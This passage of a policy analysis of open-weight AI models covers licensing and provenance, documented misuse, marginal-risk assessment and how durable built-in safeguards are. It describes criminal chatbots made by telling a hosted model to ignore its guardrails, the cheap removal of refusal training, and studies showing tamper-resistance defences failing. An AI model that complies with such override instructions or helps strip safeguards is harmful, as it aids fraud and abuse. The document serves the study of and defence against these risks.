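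Given these error rates, a match justifies asking questions but doesn't prove copying. In July 2025 an anonymous group accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro model on Alibaba's Qwen, citing a correlation of 0.927 between statistics of the two models' weights. Huawei denied it, other programmers disputed the method, and the question was never settled. In Cursor's case, the users had found Kimi's name, so they didn't need statistics.

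### Do these conventions amount to standards?

A standard needs a written requirement, someone to maintain it and a way to check that people follow it. Safetensors meets all three conditions, since it has a published specification and loading software rejects malformed files. The other conventions don't meet all three. Hugging Face's parent labels are optional and can be wrong. SPDX and CycloneDX, two standards for listing a software product's components, now cover AI models, but Jewitt and colleagues note that such tools rely on existing licence information, which most models lack.

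In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool for signing models. A signature confirms who published a file and that nobody has altered it since. Signatures would expose both Mithril's trick and tampering by an intruder on the hub, a real concern after the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. They don't show how a model behaves, and few makers of variants use them.

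Hugging Face comes closest to a governing body, because it can remove a model or restrict access to it. In 2022 it blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, which a YouTuber had fine-tuned on posts from one of 4chan's most offensive boards. People had already downloaded the model more than 1,000 times, and copies survived elsewhere. The company's rules apply only on its own site, and it mostly acts on user reports, so a harmful variant that nobody reports can stay up.

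Defenders of this loose arrangement can point to open-source software, which has hundreds of Linux distributions and no central authority. Variety lets people try ideas that a committee would reject, and competition can push developers to drop bad terms. Willison wrote in April 2025 that Llama's awkward licence was becoming a liability now that the models had strong rivals, and Meta chose Apache 2.0 for Muse Glimmer the next year. Chae and colleagues acknowledge another objection to common rules, that mandatory disclosures such as privacy notices often cost a lot and inform hardly anyone. They reply that model cards are for developers, who can use them better than ordinary consumers can.

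The comparison with software supports variety among models, but not disorder in their licences and documentation. Open-source projects vary too, but they share standards such as a short list of well-understood licences, version numbers and a public register of security flaws. Jewitt and colleagues found incomplete licence information in more than 90 per cent of the models they examined, while a study they cite found it in 7 to 15 per cent of packages on three large software libraries. Programmers can also read source code to see what someone has changed, but nobody can do that with billions of weights. Users of models therefore depend more on documentation than users of software do, even though they get less of it.

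Licences would be the hardest part of a common standard to agree on. When Kimi K2 appeared, Maffulli (2025) raised its licence terms on the Open Source Initiative's mailing list in *A new kind of badgeware license?*. "Badgeware" is an old name for software whose users must display the maker's brand, so the argument is familiar. The Initiative's definition of open source rules out any ban on particular uses, so no single licence can meet it and also include the acceptable-use policy that Chae and colleagues want built into a revised Apache licence.

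Provenance and documentation involve no such conflict of principle. Hugging Face could refuse uploads that lack a licence file or a named parent model, and automatically copy the parent's safety information to the variant's page. Some uploaders would enter false information or move to another site. But many gaps arise because people accept whatever the software fills in, and better defaults would fix those with little effort.

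## What misuse has been documented, and how much does openness add to it?

People have used open-weight models to make sexual images of children, to write phishing emails and to build a chatbot for military planners. The marginal risk of releasing a model's weights is the harm the release adds beyond what the same people could have done without them. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a broad consensus that openness should be judged by its marginal risk, and notes that a release can also reduce a risk.

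### The marginal-risk test

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned the idea into a six-step test based on how computer-security specialists analyse threats. The analyst first identifies the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, because a lone hacker and a government work differently. The second step is to establish how much of this harm occurs without open models, and the third is to identify existing protections, such as spam filters or criminal law. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the harm, asks how easily defenders could adapt, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

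Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases.

| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Sexual images of real people without consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Hackers, from individuals to states, look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups target celebrities and people they know |
| 2. Existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools | Photoshop and face-swapping; one earlier bot made over 100,000 images |
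| 3. Existing defences | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws | Social media platforms can remove images |
| 4. Evidence that open models add harm | No known successful use by attackers | Variants that depict a chosen person, with real victims |
| 5. Ease of defence | Defenders can use the same models | Hard, since the models run on a phone or laptop |
| 6. Main assumption or uncertainty | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | Old models stay in use whatever safeguards new ones have |

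Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low in the first case and considerable in the second. The first judgment dates from February 2024, and models have become much better at hacking since then. They also applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six studies may have been right about the dangers, but they did not show that open models increased them.

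The answer can change a great deal with the baseline, as an invented example shows. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year at some kind of fraud. With existing tools 2.0 per cent of the attempts succeed, with a misused closed model 2.8 per cent, and with an open model 3.0 per cent. Then

added harm = attempts × (success rate with the open model − success rate at the baseline)

The open release adds 1,000 × (0.030 − 0.020) = 10 successful frauds a year compared with existing tools, and 2 compared with the closed model. A developer who quotes only the second figure assumes that criminals can already misuse the closed model and that its owner won't stop them. If the owner improves its filters and the closed model's rate falls to 2.1 per cent the following year, the open release adds 9 frauds compared with the closed model that year.

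The calculation also assumes that the number of attempts stays the same. If a free, private tool leads to another 200 attempts, the open model produces 36 frauds, 16 more than existing tools did. For fake sexual images, additional attempts probably matter more than the success rate, because anyone with a suitable tool can make one.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't weigh the harms of a release against its benefits and can't cover risks nobody has thought of. They also left out scenarios in which AI systems take control.

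### Sexual abuse imagery and deepfakes

The best evidence on AI-generated sexual images of children comes from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity with legal permission to examine them. The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that its analysts assessed 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025. Of these, 4,586 were images and 3,443 were videos, compared with 13 videos in 2024. Analysts assessed 6,310 images in the first half of 2026 alone, according to bdnews24's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed* (2026). That monthly rate is about 2.75 times the 2025 rate. These counts depend partly on where and how hard the analysts looked. AI material was still a small share of everything the charity dealt with in 2025.

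The charity calls open-source models the "tool of choice" for offenders who make this material. Its analysts base this partly on offenders' forums, where users warn one another against hosted services such as xAI's Grok Imagine because the operator could keep records and trace them. Some forums ban members who use such services. In December 2025, analysts found 202 variants offered on a single forum, including some that imitated identified victims. Open weights are close to necessary for these offenders because hosted services make it difficult to work unobserved and to train variants on illegal images.

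For images of adults, *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counts the tools rather than the pictures. The researchers searched the records of Hugging Face and Civitai, a site for sharing image models, and found almost 35,000 variants built to depict identifiable people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of about 2,000 variants examined more closely, 96 per cent depicted women. The targets ranged from world-famous celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

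Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, and inferred each variant's purpose from its name, tags and description. One download may lead to thousands of images or none. Privately shared variants don't appear in the count. Because the study covered only downloadable models, it can't show how many users would have turned to a closed model or Photoshop instead.

Two image generators released in 2022 allow a rough comparison between closed and open models. OpenAI launched DALL-E 2, which was closed, in April, and Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion in August. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, found no evidence that anyone had used DALL-E 2 on a large scale to make sexual images of particular people, although researchers got some explicit content past its filters. Stable Diffusion also had a filter, but anyone who had downloaded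 the model could switch it off. Within months, online communities were trading variants and instructions for making such images.

The two differed in training data as well as openness. OpenAI had filtered explicit images out of its data, while Stability AI had used a weakly filtered collection that contained a substantial amount of pornography and some child abuse material. An open model trained on cleaner data might have caused less harm.

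More recent figures on video generators support this. Kamachee and colleagues compared ten families of open-weight video models on Civitai and an archive of the site. Four families accounted for 91 per cent of the search results for sexually explicit variants, and Alibaba's Wan 2.x alone for 62 per cent. Mochi 1 had 13.6 per cent of the results for ordinary variants but only 0.7 per cent of the explicit ones. All ten families have public weights, so openness cannot explain why people who want explicit material favour some over others. The search results include legal pornography as well as images of people who never consented, so they are only a rough guide to abuse.

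A closed model can also cause harm on a large scale if its operator allows it. Over nine days around the start of 2026, users of Grok, which xAI runs on its own computers, filled the social network X with sexualised pictures. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of them showed women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the total for men, women and children at about 3 million. The group used an AI-assisted check on a sample of 20,000 images, which classed 12,995 (65 per cent) as sexualised, and applied that share to the 4.6 million images Grok had made (The Decoder, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*).

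None of this required open weights. xAI restricted the feature in January after governments objected, but nobody can do the same to the copies of Stable Diffusion on people's own computers. For making sexual images of adults, open weights help mainly by offering privacy, model variants that depict a chosen person, and permanence.

### Fraud and cybercrime

The first well-known criminal chatbot, WormGPT, went on sale in June 2023. It ran on an open model from EleutherAI, and its creator shut it down after the journalist Brian Krebs identified him. Other sellers have reused the name. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* describes two of these later versions, which the security company Cato Networks found on BreachForums, a marketplace for stolen data. Both could write phishing emails and malicious code.

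One of the two chatbots, posted in October 2024, ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. The other, which appeared in February 2025, was little more than xAI's hosted Grok with hidden instructions to ignore its guardrails. Cato's researchers identified the underlying models partly by getting the chatbots to reveal their instructions. Open weights were not necessary, since both types of model served the purpose, but they do make the chatbot harder to shut down. xAI could in theory recognise the instructions and cut off the seller's account, whereas the seller of the Mixtral version can run it on any rented computer. Cato's Vitaly Simonovich warned that even cutting off accounts can become a game of cat and mouse.

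Sellers of such chatbots typically charge €60 to €100 a month, or €5,000 for a private installation. Open-weight models are free to download, so these prices suggest that many buyers lack the skill or patience to set one up themselves. For now, that limits how much releasing a model alone helps the least capable criminals.

It is much harder to say how common these tools are. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) searched three underground forums for the names of known "uncensored" models, meaning variants that no longer refuse harmful requests. The search produced 16,106 listings, of which only 32 proved relevant after further filtering and a manual check. Twenty of these advertised applications built on such models. The researchers mostly had to rely on the sellers' claims about which model they used, and sellers of criminal software have reasons to lie. The search would also have missed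 anyone who didn't name the model.

A listing shows that a tool is for sale, but not that anyone has lost money because of it. The OECD's *Mainstream AI Models Hijacked for Cybercrime via WormGPT Variants* (2025) classes the Grok and Mixtral chatbots as an incident, its term for a case in which harm has occurred, but The Record's account identifies no victim. The marginal risk also depends on existing defences. Kapoor and colleagues point out that an email filter that looks for suspicious links and senders works equally well whether a person, a closed model or an open one wrote the message.

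### Use by states

Reuters reported in November 2024 that six researchers had built ChatBIT, a Chinese military tool, by fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter Llama model to gather intelligence and help with operational decisions. Two of the six were from a laboratory of the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body. Reuters also found a paper by researchers at a Chinese state aviation company who had used Llama 2 in work on jamming enemy electronics.

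Reuters learned of both projects from the researchers' published papers. The ChatBIT paper claimed about 90 per cent of GPT-4's ability without explaining how this was measured. There was no evidence that the army had put the tool into service. A Meta research executive noted that the team had trained it on only 100,000 military dialogues, a tiny amount for a language model.

The researchers needed downloadable weights to build ChatBIT, because OpenAI would have been very unlikely to let the Chinese army fine-tune GPT-4 on its servers. But they didn't need Meta's weights, since Alibaba had already released capable Qwen models when the paper came out in June 2024. By October 2025, Reuters had also found references to DeepSeek in Chinese military tenders. Llama therefore mattered little to China's military strength, though it may have saved one group some work. The same argument would not apply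 to a country with no AI developers of its own.

States also misuse closed models. In June 2025 OpenAI reported that Russia, China, Iran, North Korea and others were using ChatGPT to write malware, produce disinformation and research targets. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, and that the model had carried out most of the operation. Anthropic detected the campaign on its own service and banned the accounts. If the group had used an open-weight model on its own computers, the victims might still have noticed the break-ins, but they would probably not have learned how much of the operation an AI model had carried out.

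### Biology

The concern with biological weapons is attacks that have not yet happened, so the evidence consists of experiments and forecasts. Uplift studies apply the marginal-risk test by comparing how well people do with an AI model against a baseline group that has only existing tools, such as a search engine. Two studies from early 2024, which Kapoor and colleagues cite, found that AI models gave no significant advantage over the internet in obtaining the relevant information.

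Results since then have been mixed. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that people with Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as people with only the internet when they drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Writing a plan is much easier than laboratory work, however. In the summer of 2025 the research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks resembling the steps of making a virus. Among those with AI models, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. A pooled estimate put its success rate at 1.4 times the other group's, but the plausible range was 0.7 to 2.6, so the models may have given no benefit.

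Both trials used closed models, so they measure how much AI helps people who already have the internet, not how much open weights add beyond closed models. They also used models from 2025, which the best open-weight models have since overtaken in general ability, so a null result for those novices is only weak evidence that Kimi K3 would not help them.

Before it released gpt-oss, OpenAI made the more relevant comparison, with existing models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that the company gave more weight than in earlier releases to how much the model would add to the harmful abilities of existing technology, because it could do little once the weights were out. Its researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, then compared it with closed models and with three open-weight ones, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2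 and Qwen3 Thinking. The fine-tuned model was less capable than OpenAI's closed model o3, and it exceeded the other open-weight models in biology only slightly, if at all.

The researchers did not fine-tune the three rival open-weight models in the same way, so even that small lead may exaggerate what gpt-oss added. On the other hand, OpenAI was judging its own product. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, contributed some of the biology tests, but OpenAI alone decided to release gpt-oss.

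In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median specialist put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent. That rose to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems, but fell back to 0.4 per cent if AI models also had safeguards and screening of synthetic DNA orders was compulsory. Most respondents expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but tests suggested that o3 had already done so by April 2025.

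These are opinions about very rare events, so the precise percentages deserve little trust. Openness matters here because the experts' remedy relies partly on safeguards, which people who have the weights can often remove. If an open-weight model ever gives novices real help in the laboratory, the remedy will have to rely more on DNA screening. None of these studies records an actual attack, so there is not yet a case of biological misuse in which to judge whether open weights were necessary or incidental.

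### Why misuse of open models is undercounted

OpenAI and Anthropic could publish their reports on state hackers because they can search the logs of their own services. The developers of Mixtral and Qwen have no such records for copies that other people run. Casper and colleagues note that this makes it harder to study the risks of open-weight models or weigh them against the benefits.

This makes the published cases a poor guide to which kind of model criminals prefer. In another invented example, 100 criminals use a closed model and 100 use an open one. If the closed model's provider catches 30 of its users and outside investigators find 3 of the open model's, the public record will contain ten times as many cases involving the closed model. The provider's count is also incomplete, since it includes only the customers it caught and chose to write about.

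Investigators of open-model misuse mostly depend on what offenders leave in public. The Internet Watch Foundation warns that variants and training images also circulate on offline devices and through encrypted networks, where its analysts can't see them. ChatBIT became known only because its makers wanted academic credit. Images sometimes carry data that identifies the model and variant used to make them, although offenders can remove it. Phishing emails usually carry no such data, which is one reason misuse is much better documented for images than for fraud.

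Tools are easier to count when they are open. Hawkins and colleagues could find 35,000 variants because these were on public websites, whereas a criminal's custom instructions for a closed model are not publicly listed. Outsiders therefore see a large supply of open tools but very little of their use. Neither the size of that supply nor the shortage of confirmed cases shows how much harm the tools cause.

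Studies that start from cases of harm show how much openness adds better than studies that start from a model. Police who examine a seized computer may learn which model its owner used, open or closed, and victim hotlines can record the model when they know it. But this evidence covers only offenders who are caught and victims who come forward.

### When each release becomes the next one's baseline

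Critics of the marginal-risk test object that it can allow any amount of harm if each step is small enough. In the invented fraud example used earlier, there were 20 successful frauds a year before any AI models. Suppose five developers then release open-weight models one after another, and each model adds only 2 frauds a year to the level its predecessor left behind. Each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small. But by the fifth release there are 30 frauds a year, 50% more than at the start, and no single assessment has recorded the full increase of 10.

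OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss partly by comparing it with open-weight models that Chinese developers had released earlier in 2025, and gpt-oss then became part of the baseline for later releases. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, call this approach "a moving target". They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks, without comparable evaluations. Tse and colleagues note that a comparison on release day can't settle how much harm will follow, because later fine-tuning may weaken a model's protections. They also note that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with a baseline.

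Defenders of the test can reply that it does not require the baseline to move. Kapoor and colleagues explicitly allow comparisons with situations other than the present, including hypothetical ones. An assessor could fix the baseline at, for example, the tools available in 2022, and report the total increase since then alongside the latest step. In the fraud example, the fifth developer would report a latest increase of 2 and a total increase of 10.

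Which figure to use depends on the decision. A developer deciding whether to release one model needs the figure of 2, because withholding that model would not undo the four earlier releases. A government deciding whether to allow such releases in general needs the figure of 10, because its rule would apply to all five. The objection holds against developers who use the smaller figure to oppose any general rule, but it doesn't show that the fifth release alone does much harm.

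A fixed baseline also makes the total effect harder to estimate. Criminals and banks would have adopted new methods after 2022 even without open-weight models, and nobody can observe how fraud would have changed as a result. The older the baseline, the more the estimate relies on guesswork. A developer can measure what the latest model adds by running it and an earlier model on the same tasks, which is probably why that figure appears in release announcements and the cumulative one rarely does.

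## How durable are the safeguards in a released model?

The harm a release adds depends partly on whether the safeguards in its weights still work after others train the model further. The most common of these safeguards is refusal training.

### Refusals change conduct more than knowledge

A language model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, before refusal training begins. Refusal training rewards the model for declining certain requests. The model must recognise those requests, but it can keep the facts it would have used to answer them. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* likewise says that refusals and output filters "don't change the knowledge stored in the underlying model". *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities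 and rarely alters them.

Anyone who has a model's weights can undo its refusal training for a tiny fraction of what the model cost to train. In release tests on gpt-oss, OpenAI's researchers cut the model's refusals to nearly zero without lowering its scores on general benchmarks.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how widespread this weakness is by trying to remove the safeguards from 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. They counted only results in which the model kept at least 90 per cent of its score on a general test. They rated answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that were compliant, specific and convincing. Every model reached a score above 0.74. Early tests on two models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave similar results, so larger models are not automatically safer. The additional safety training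 Meta gave Muse Spark Open before release probably has the same weakness, at least where it teaches the model to refuse.

### Losing safeguards by accident

People also weaken safeguards without meaning to. Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can erode a model's refusals. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 8B Instruct averaged 0.35 on the harmfulness scale after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 0.85 after deliberate tampering. The models lost little general ability, so the people fine-tuning them would have had no obvious sign of a problem.

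A likely reason is that the new examples contain no refusals. Training adjusts the weights to fit those examples, and the loss does not reward the model for continuing to refuse requests that are absent from them.

Some purpose-built safeguards are just as fragile. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal activations when it deals with a dangerous topic. When they trained the protected model on ordinary encyclopedia text unrelated to the topic, the protection quickly stopped working.

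A company that fine-tunes a model on its customer-service records has no reason to suspect that it has changed how the model answers questions about poisons. Weak refusals in a variant are therefore not evidence that its maker meant to weaken them.

### What the provider of a closed model can still do

Closed models have a related weakness. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a study in which Zhan and colleagues removed a closed model's protections through the provider's fine-tuning service. The weakness therefore comes from how developers train refusals, and keeping the weights secret doesn't fix it.

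But the provider of a fine-tuning service runs the training itself, so it can check a customer's examples beforehand and test the resulting model afterwards. Neither check is reliable, and Hossain and colleagues cite work showing that customers can disguise harmful training data well enough to pass the provider's screening. If that happens, the provider can still monitor what the customer does with the model, close the account, and repair or withdraw the model.

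Some defences act during later fine-tuning, and others repair a model after somebody has damaged it. Hossain and colleagues point out that both kinds need someone in control of the process, so they suit hosted services. The developer of an open-weight model has to build in all its protection before release.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Researchers have responded by trying to train safeguards that survive further training. Two well-known methods date from 2024. RepNoise pushes the model's activations on harmful answers towards random noise, so that later training has less to work with. TAR rehearses attacks during safety training. In simplified form, methods like TAR minimise

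L(w) = L_align(w) + λ R(w′)

Here w is the list of weights the developer will release, and L_align is low when the model is both safe and useful. The developer simulates an attack on w, which produces the altered weights w′. The penalty R is high if the altered model behaves badly, and λ sets how much R counts. A low total means the model behaves well both before and after the simulated attack.

The encouraging results from the original tests of both methods didn't hold up when Qi and colleagues repeated the tests with small changes, such as a different random seed. Hossain and colleagues found that TAR also reduced a Llama 3 model's score on a general test from 0.45 to about 0.18. Part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, but the protected model also got more questions wrong. TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score by only 0.12.

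Newer methods have done little better. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reviewed fifteen defences, twelve of them published since 2025. Most are designed to stop a model from learning harmful behaviour, and the others to make the model useless if somebody trains it to be harmful.

Zloczower and colleagues applied six of the defences to four open-weight models and tested each combination in three settings, for a total of 72 runs. In every run, the model ended up more harmful than it was at release. Harmfulness rose by an average of 0.372 on the same 0-to-1 scale, and in one setting the six protected versions of Llama 3.1 8B ended within 0.013 of the unprotected model.

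There were exceptions. One defence kept harmfulness low throughout on one of the four models, and in several other runs the model became more harmful only as it lost general ability. But the researchers used one ordinary form of harmful training without adapting it to each defence, so someone who studied a particular defence might get past it faster.

The formula helps to explain these failures. The simulated attack has a limited length, and the penalty applies only to the weights it reaches. An attacker who goes further ends up with weights that the developer never tested or trained against. Other defences make different assumptions about what the attacker will do, but Zloczower and colleagues found that all fifteen rely on limited ones. Simulating a longer attack doesn't solve this, because the developer has to stop before release and the attacker decides afterwards how long to continue.

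Developers' own figures deserve some suspicion. According to a review by Casper and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues, papers on these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful training, while independent testers find that the best methods last only several hundred. Defences that try to slow harmful training may also face theoretical limits, according to *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), which suggests that researchers look to cryptography or changes in model design instead.

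Unlearning is more ambitious because it tries to remove the knowledge itself. After ordinary training, the developer adjusts the weights until the model does badly on a chosen subject. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested a recent method, MaxEnt, which trains a model to be as uncertain as possible about text on the unwanted subject. This worked at first, but a small amount of fine-tuning reversed most of the effect. The model could hardly have relearned a whole field from so little text, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

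### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

Knowledge is so hard to remove from a trained model that a developer may try not to teach it at all. *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, is the most thorough public test of this idea. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and on 550 billion tokens, varying how much text about dangerous biology they filtered out of the training data.

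The filter had two stages. The first flagged documents containing terms typical of papers on dangerous biology, and more than 90 per cent of the documents passed without further review. In the second, a small language model classified the flagged documents, separating those about dangerous subjects from those that only used the same vocabulary. This stage took about 0.83 per cent as much computation as training the main model. The strictest version of the filter skipped it and discarded every flagged document, or 8.42 per cent of those in the main training phase.

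To measure what the models had learned, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Each question has four options, so guessing should score 25 per cent, but always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

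On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than guessing. They showed no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, more than ten times as much as the best earlier safeguards could withstand. Training on encyclopedia text, which had disabled circuit breaking, did not restore the missing knowledge.

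Supplying the missing information in the prompt defeated the filter. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models answered well because they could still read and reason about the text they were given. Adding circuit breaking made this approach much harder, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and relevant documents in the prompt.

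O'Brien and colleagues play down the danger when a search tool can find the information, since a person could use the same tool without the model. Their argument is fair when the answer is in a single abstract, but less convincing when a capable AI agent can read and combine hundreds of papers, which would save a novice much more work than looking up one fact.

The researchers also trained the model on false biology, hoping that false information would be harder to correct than gaps in its knowledge. They had another model rewrite the dangerous documents with errors and added the rewritten versions to the training data. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores. The false documents may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

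All these results come from small models that were weaker than other open-weight models of their size and had not been trained to follow instructions. In addition, a multiple-choice test measures factual knowledge rather than the ability to plan or troubleshoot laboratory work.

### Why gpt-oss gave a weaker result

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, the company reused filters from GPT-4o to remove hazardous material, especially about biosecurity, from the training data, and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Its researchers then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut this way. They expected o4-mini to do better on biology, but gpt-oss did about as well as its general ability would predict.

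The two studies tested different things, so their results are compatible. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove a subject entirely, while the comparison with o4-mini mainly shows the effect of halving the amount of biology in the training data. Most of the important facts probably appear many times in a large model's training data, so the model can still learn them from half the documents. The OpenAI researchers concluded only that filtering had produced no "easy wins".

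OpenAI's result still suggests that a light filter may not be enough. Casper and colleagues infer from the mixed evidence that success may depend on the details of the filter, which model cards often omit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites the tenfold improvement reported in *Deep Ignorance*, but adds that researchers don't yet know which abilities filtering works for or how to do it well at scale.

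### Putting dangerous knowledge in removable parts

A stricter filter catches more dangerous documents but also discards more useful science, a trade-off that *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes as inevitable. Filtering also produces a single model with fixed gaps, so a developer has to train two models to offer a version with full knowledge of virology to a vetted laboratory and one without it to the public.

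In July 2026, Roland and colleagues, from the company AE Studio and from Anthropic, published a method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) that needs only one training run. GRAM adds a small group of extra weights, or module, to each layer of the network for every sensitive subject. The output of this part of the layer is

h_out = E_core(h_in) + Σ m_i E_i(h_in)

Here h_in is the list of numbers entering this part of the layer, E_core is the main block of weights and E_i is the module for subject i. The switch m_i is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off.

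During training, the subject of each batch of text determines which weights change. When the model trains on virology papers, the main weights and the virology module both contribute to the prediction. The training program always updates the module but updates the main weights only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment), so most virology-specific knowledge collects in the module. On general text, the program always updates the main weights and occasionally switches on a random module so that the model learns to work with or without it. Deleting the module after training removes the knowledge it holds.

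Roland and colleagues measured the results with a compute ratio:

compute ratio = training the ordinary model needed to reach the same loss / its full training

The ordinary model is trained on all the data in the usual way. A model with a ratio of 1 on virology text predicts such text as well as the ordinary model does, while one with a ratio of 0.6 does only as well as the ordinary model did 60 per cent of the way through training.

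The researchers first trained a model with 26 million parameters on two million children's stories, with separate modules for four of the 48 topics. When a topic's module was on, the average ratio for that topic was 0.95. In one case where the module was off, the ratio fell to 0.61, below the 0.65 of a model trained without that topic. Neither figure is near zero because a model can use general patterns in English to predict much of a story on a topic missing from its training data.

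Roland and colleagues then trained a model with 800 million parameters on web pages, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialised code. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering, with little effect on general performance. Because each of the four modules can be kept or deleted, one training run gives sixteen possible versions of the model. GRAM also worked about as well as filtering at seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and larger models fell further behind the ordinary model on the deleted subject. They caution that this is a relative measure, and that larger models are still better at the deleted subjects in absolute terms.

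A developer could delete the sensitive modules before publishing a model's weights and keep the complete model for trusted customers. If it wants only the public version, filtering the training data is enough. Roland and colleagues got similar results in most tests by training a model on filtered data and then adding the sensitive subjects back with adapters, which a developer could also keep private.

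GRAM's clearest advantage over both is that it works better with unlabelled data. When the researchers removed the labels from half the training text, the compute ratio on unwanted subjects was 0.85 with filtering, which let the unlabelled dangerous documents through, and 0.60 with GRAM. Roland and colleagues think that once a module starts to specialise, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from similar unlabelled text. This matters because nobody can label a web-sized collection perfectly. However, the labels in this test were removed at random, while a real classifier would probably miss the same kinds of document repeatedly.

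The evidence that GRAM resists tampering is much weaker than the evidence for filtering. Roland and colleagues tested it with about half a million tokens of further training, roughly one six-hundredth of the amount in *Deep Ignorance*. They expect an attacker with much more data to recover some of the knowledge, as would also happen with a filtered model. They measured how well the model predicts text, not what it can do. They also did not test whether training the model to follow instructions would spread the dangerous knowledge back into the main weights.

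*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), published in October, addresses that last problem in a mixture-of-experts model, the type of design Kimi K3 uses. Its method moves hazardous knowledge into particular experts, which the developer removes before release. It reports that the knowledge did not return to the rest of the model during instruction training, because text on the hazardous subjects still passed mainly through those experts. The same month, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applied a related method to models with up to 32 billion parameters, about 1 per cent of the size of Kimi K3, to remove unwanted behaviour rather than dangerous knowledge.

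Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models and is not sure it ever will, but in a July 2026 statement on open-weight models it mentioned modular training as a possible way to make them safer. The company favours closed models for its most advanced work, so an open-weight developer would have to adopt the method before it could make much difference to public releases.

### Which dangers does filtering suit?

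The evidence for filtering is much stronger for some dangers than for others. Modular training probably has the same limits because it also has to sort text by subject.

| Danger | How well filtering suits it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist knowledge of dangerous pathogens | Well, in small models | It comes from a fairly small set of technical documents |
| A narrow topic within a science | Less well | The model may work it out from related material |
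| Abusive language, or willingness to help with harmful requests | Poorly | Neither depends on precise facts |
| Phishing and similar fraud | Hardly at all | It mostly takes ordinary writing skill |
| Hacking | Uncertain | Attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge |

O'Brien and colleagues drew the distinction between knowledge and behaviour to explain a result from two other groups. Models trained without toxic and other harmful text were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. Those groups suggested that a model has to learn what harmful behaviour looks like to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues think this may be true of rudeness or compliance, which a model can pick up from almost any text. They think it is less likely to be true of a laboratory technique, which appears in only a few documents and which a model can't reproduce without the details. This hypothesis fits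 the results so far.

Cybersecurity is the hardest case for filtering. To repair a flaw, a programmer has to understand how someone could exploit it, so a model without that knowledge would be much less useful to defenders. Casper and colleagues list separating such closely connected abilities as an open problem for filtering, and Anthropic accepts that some of them may not be cleanly separable by any method.

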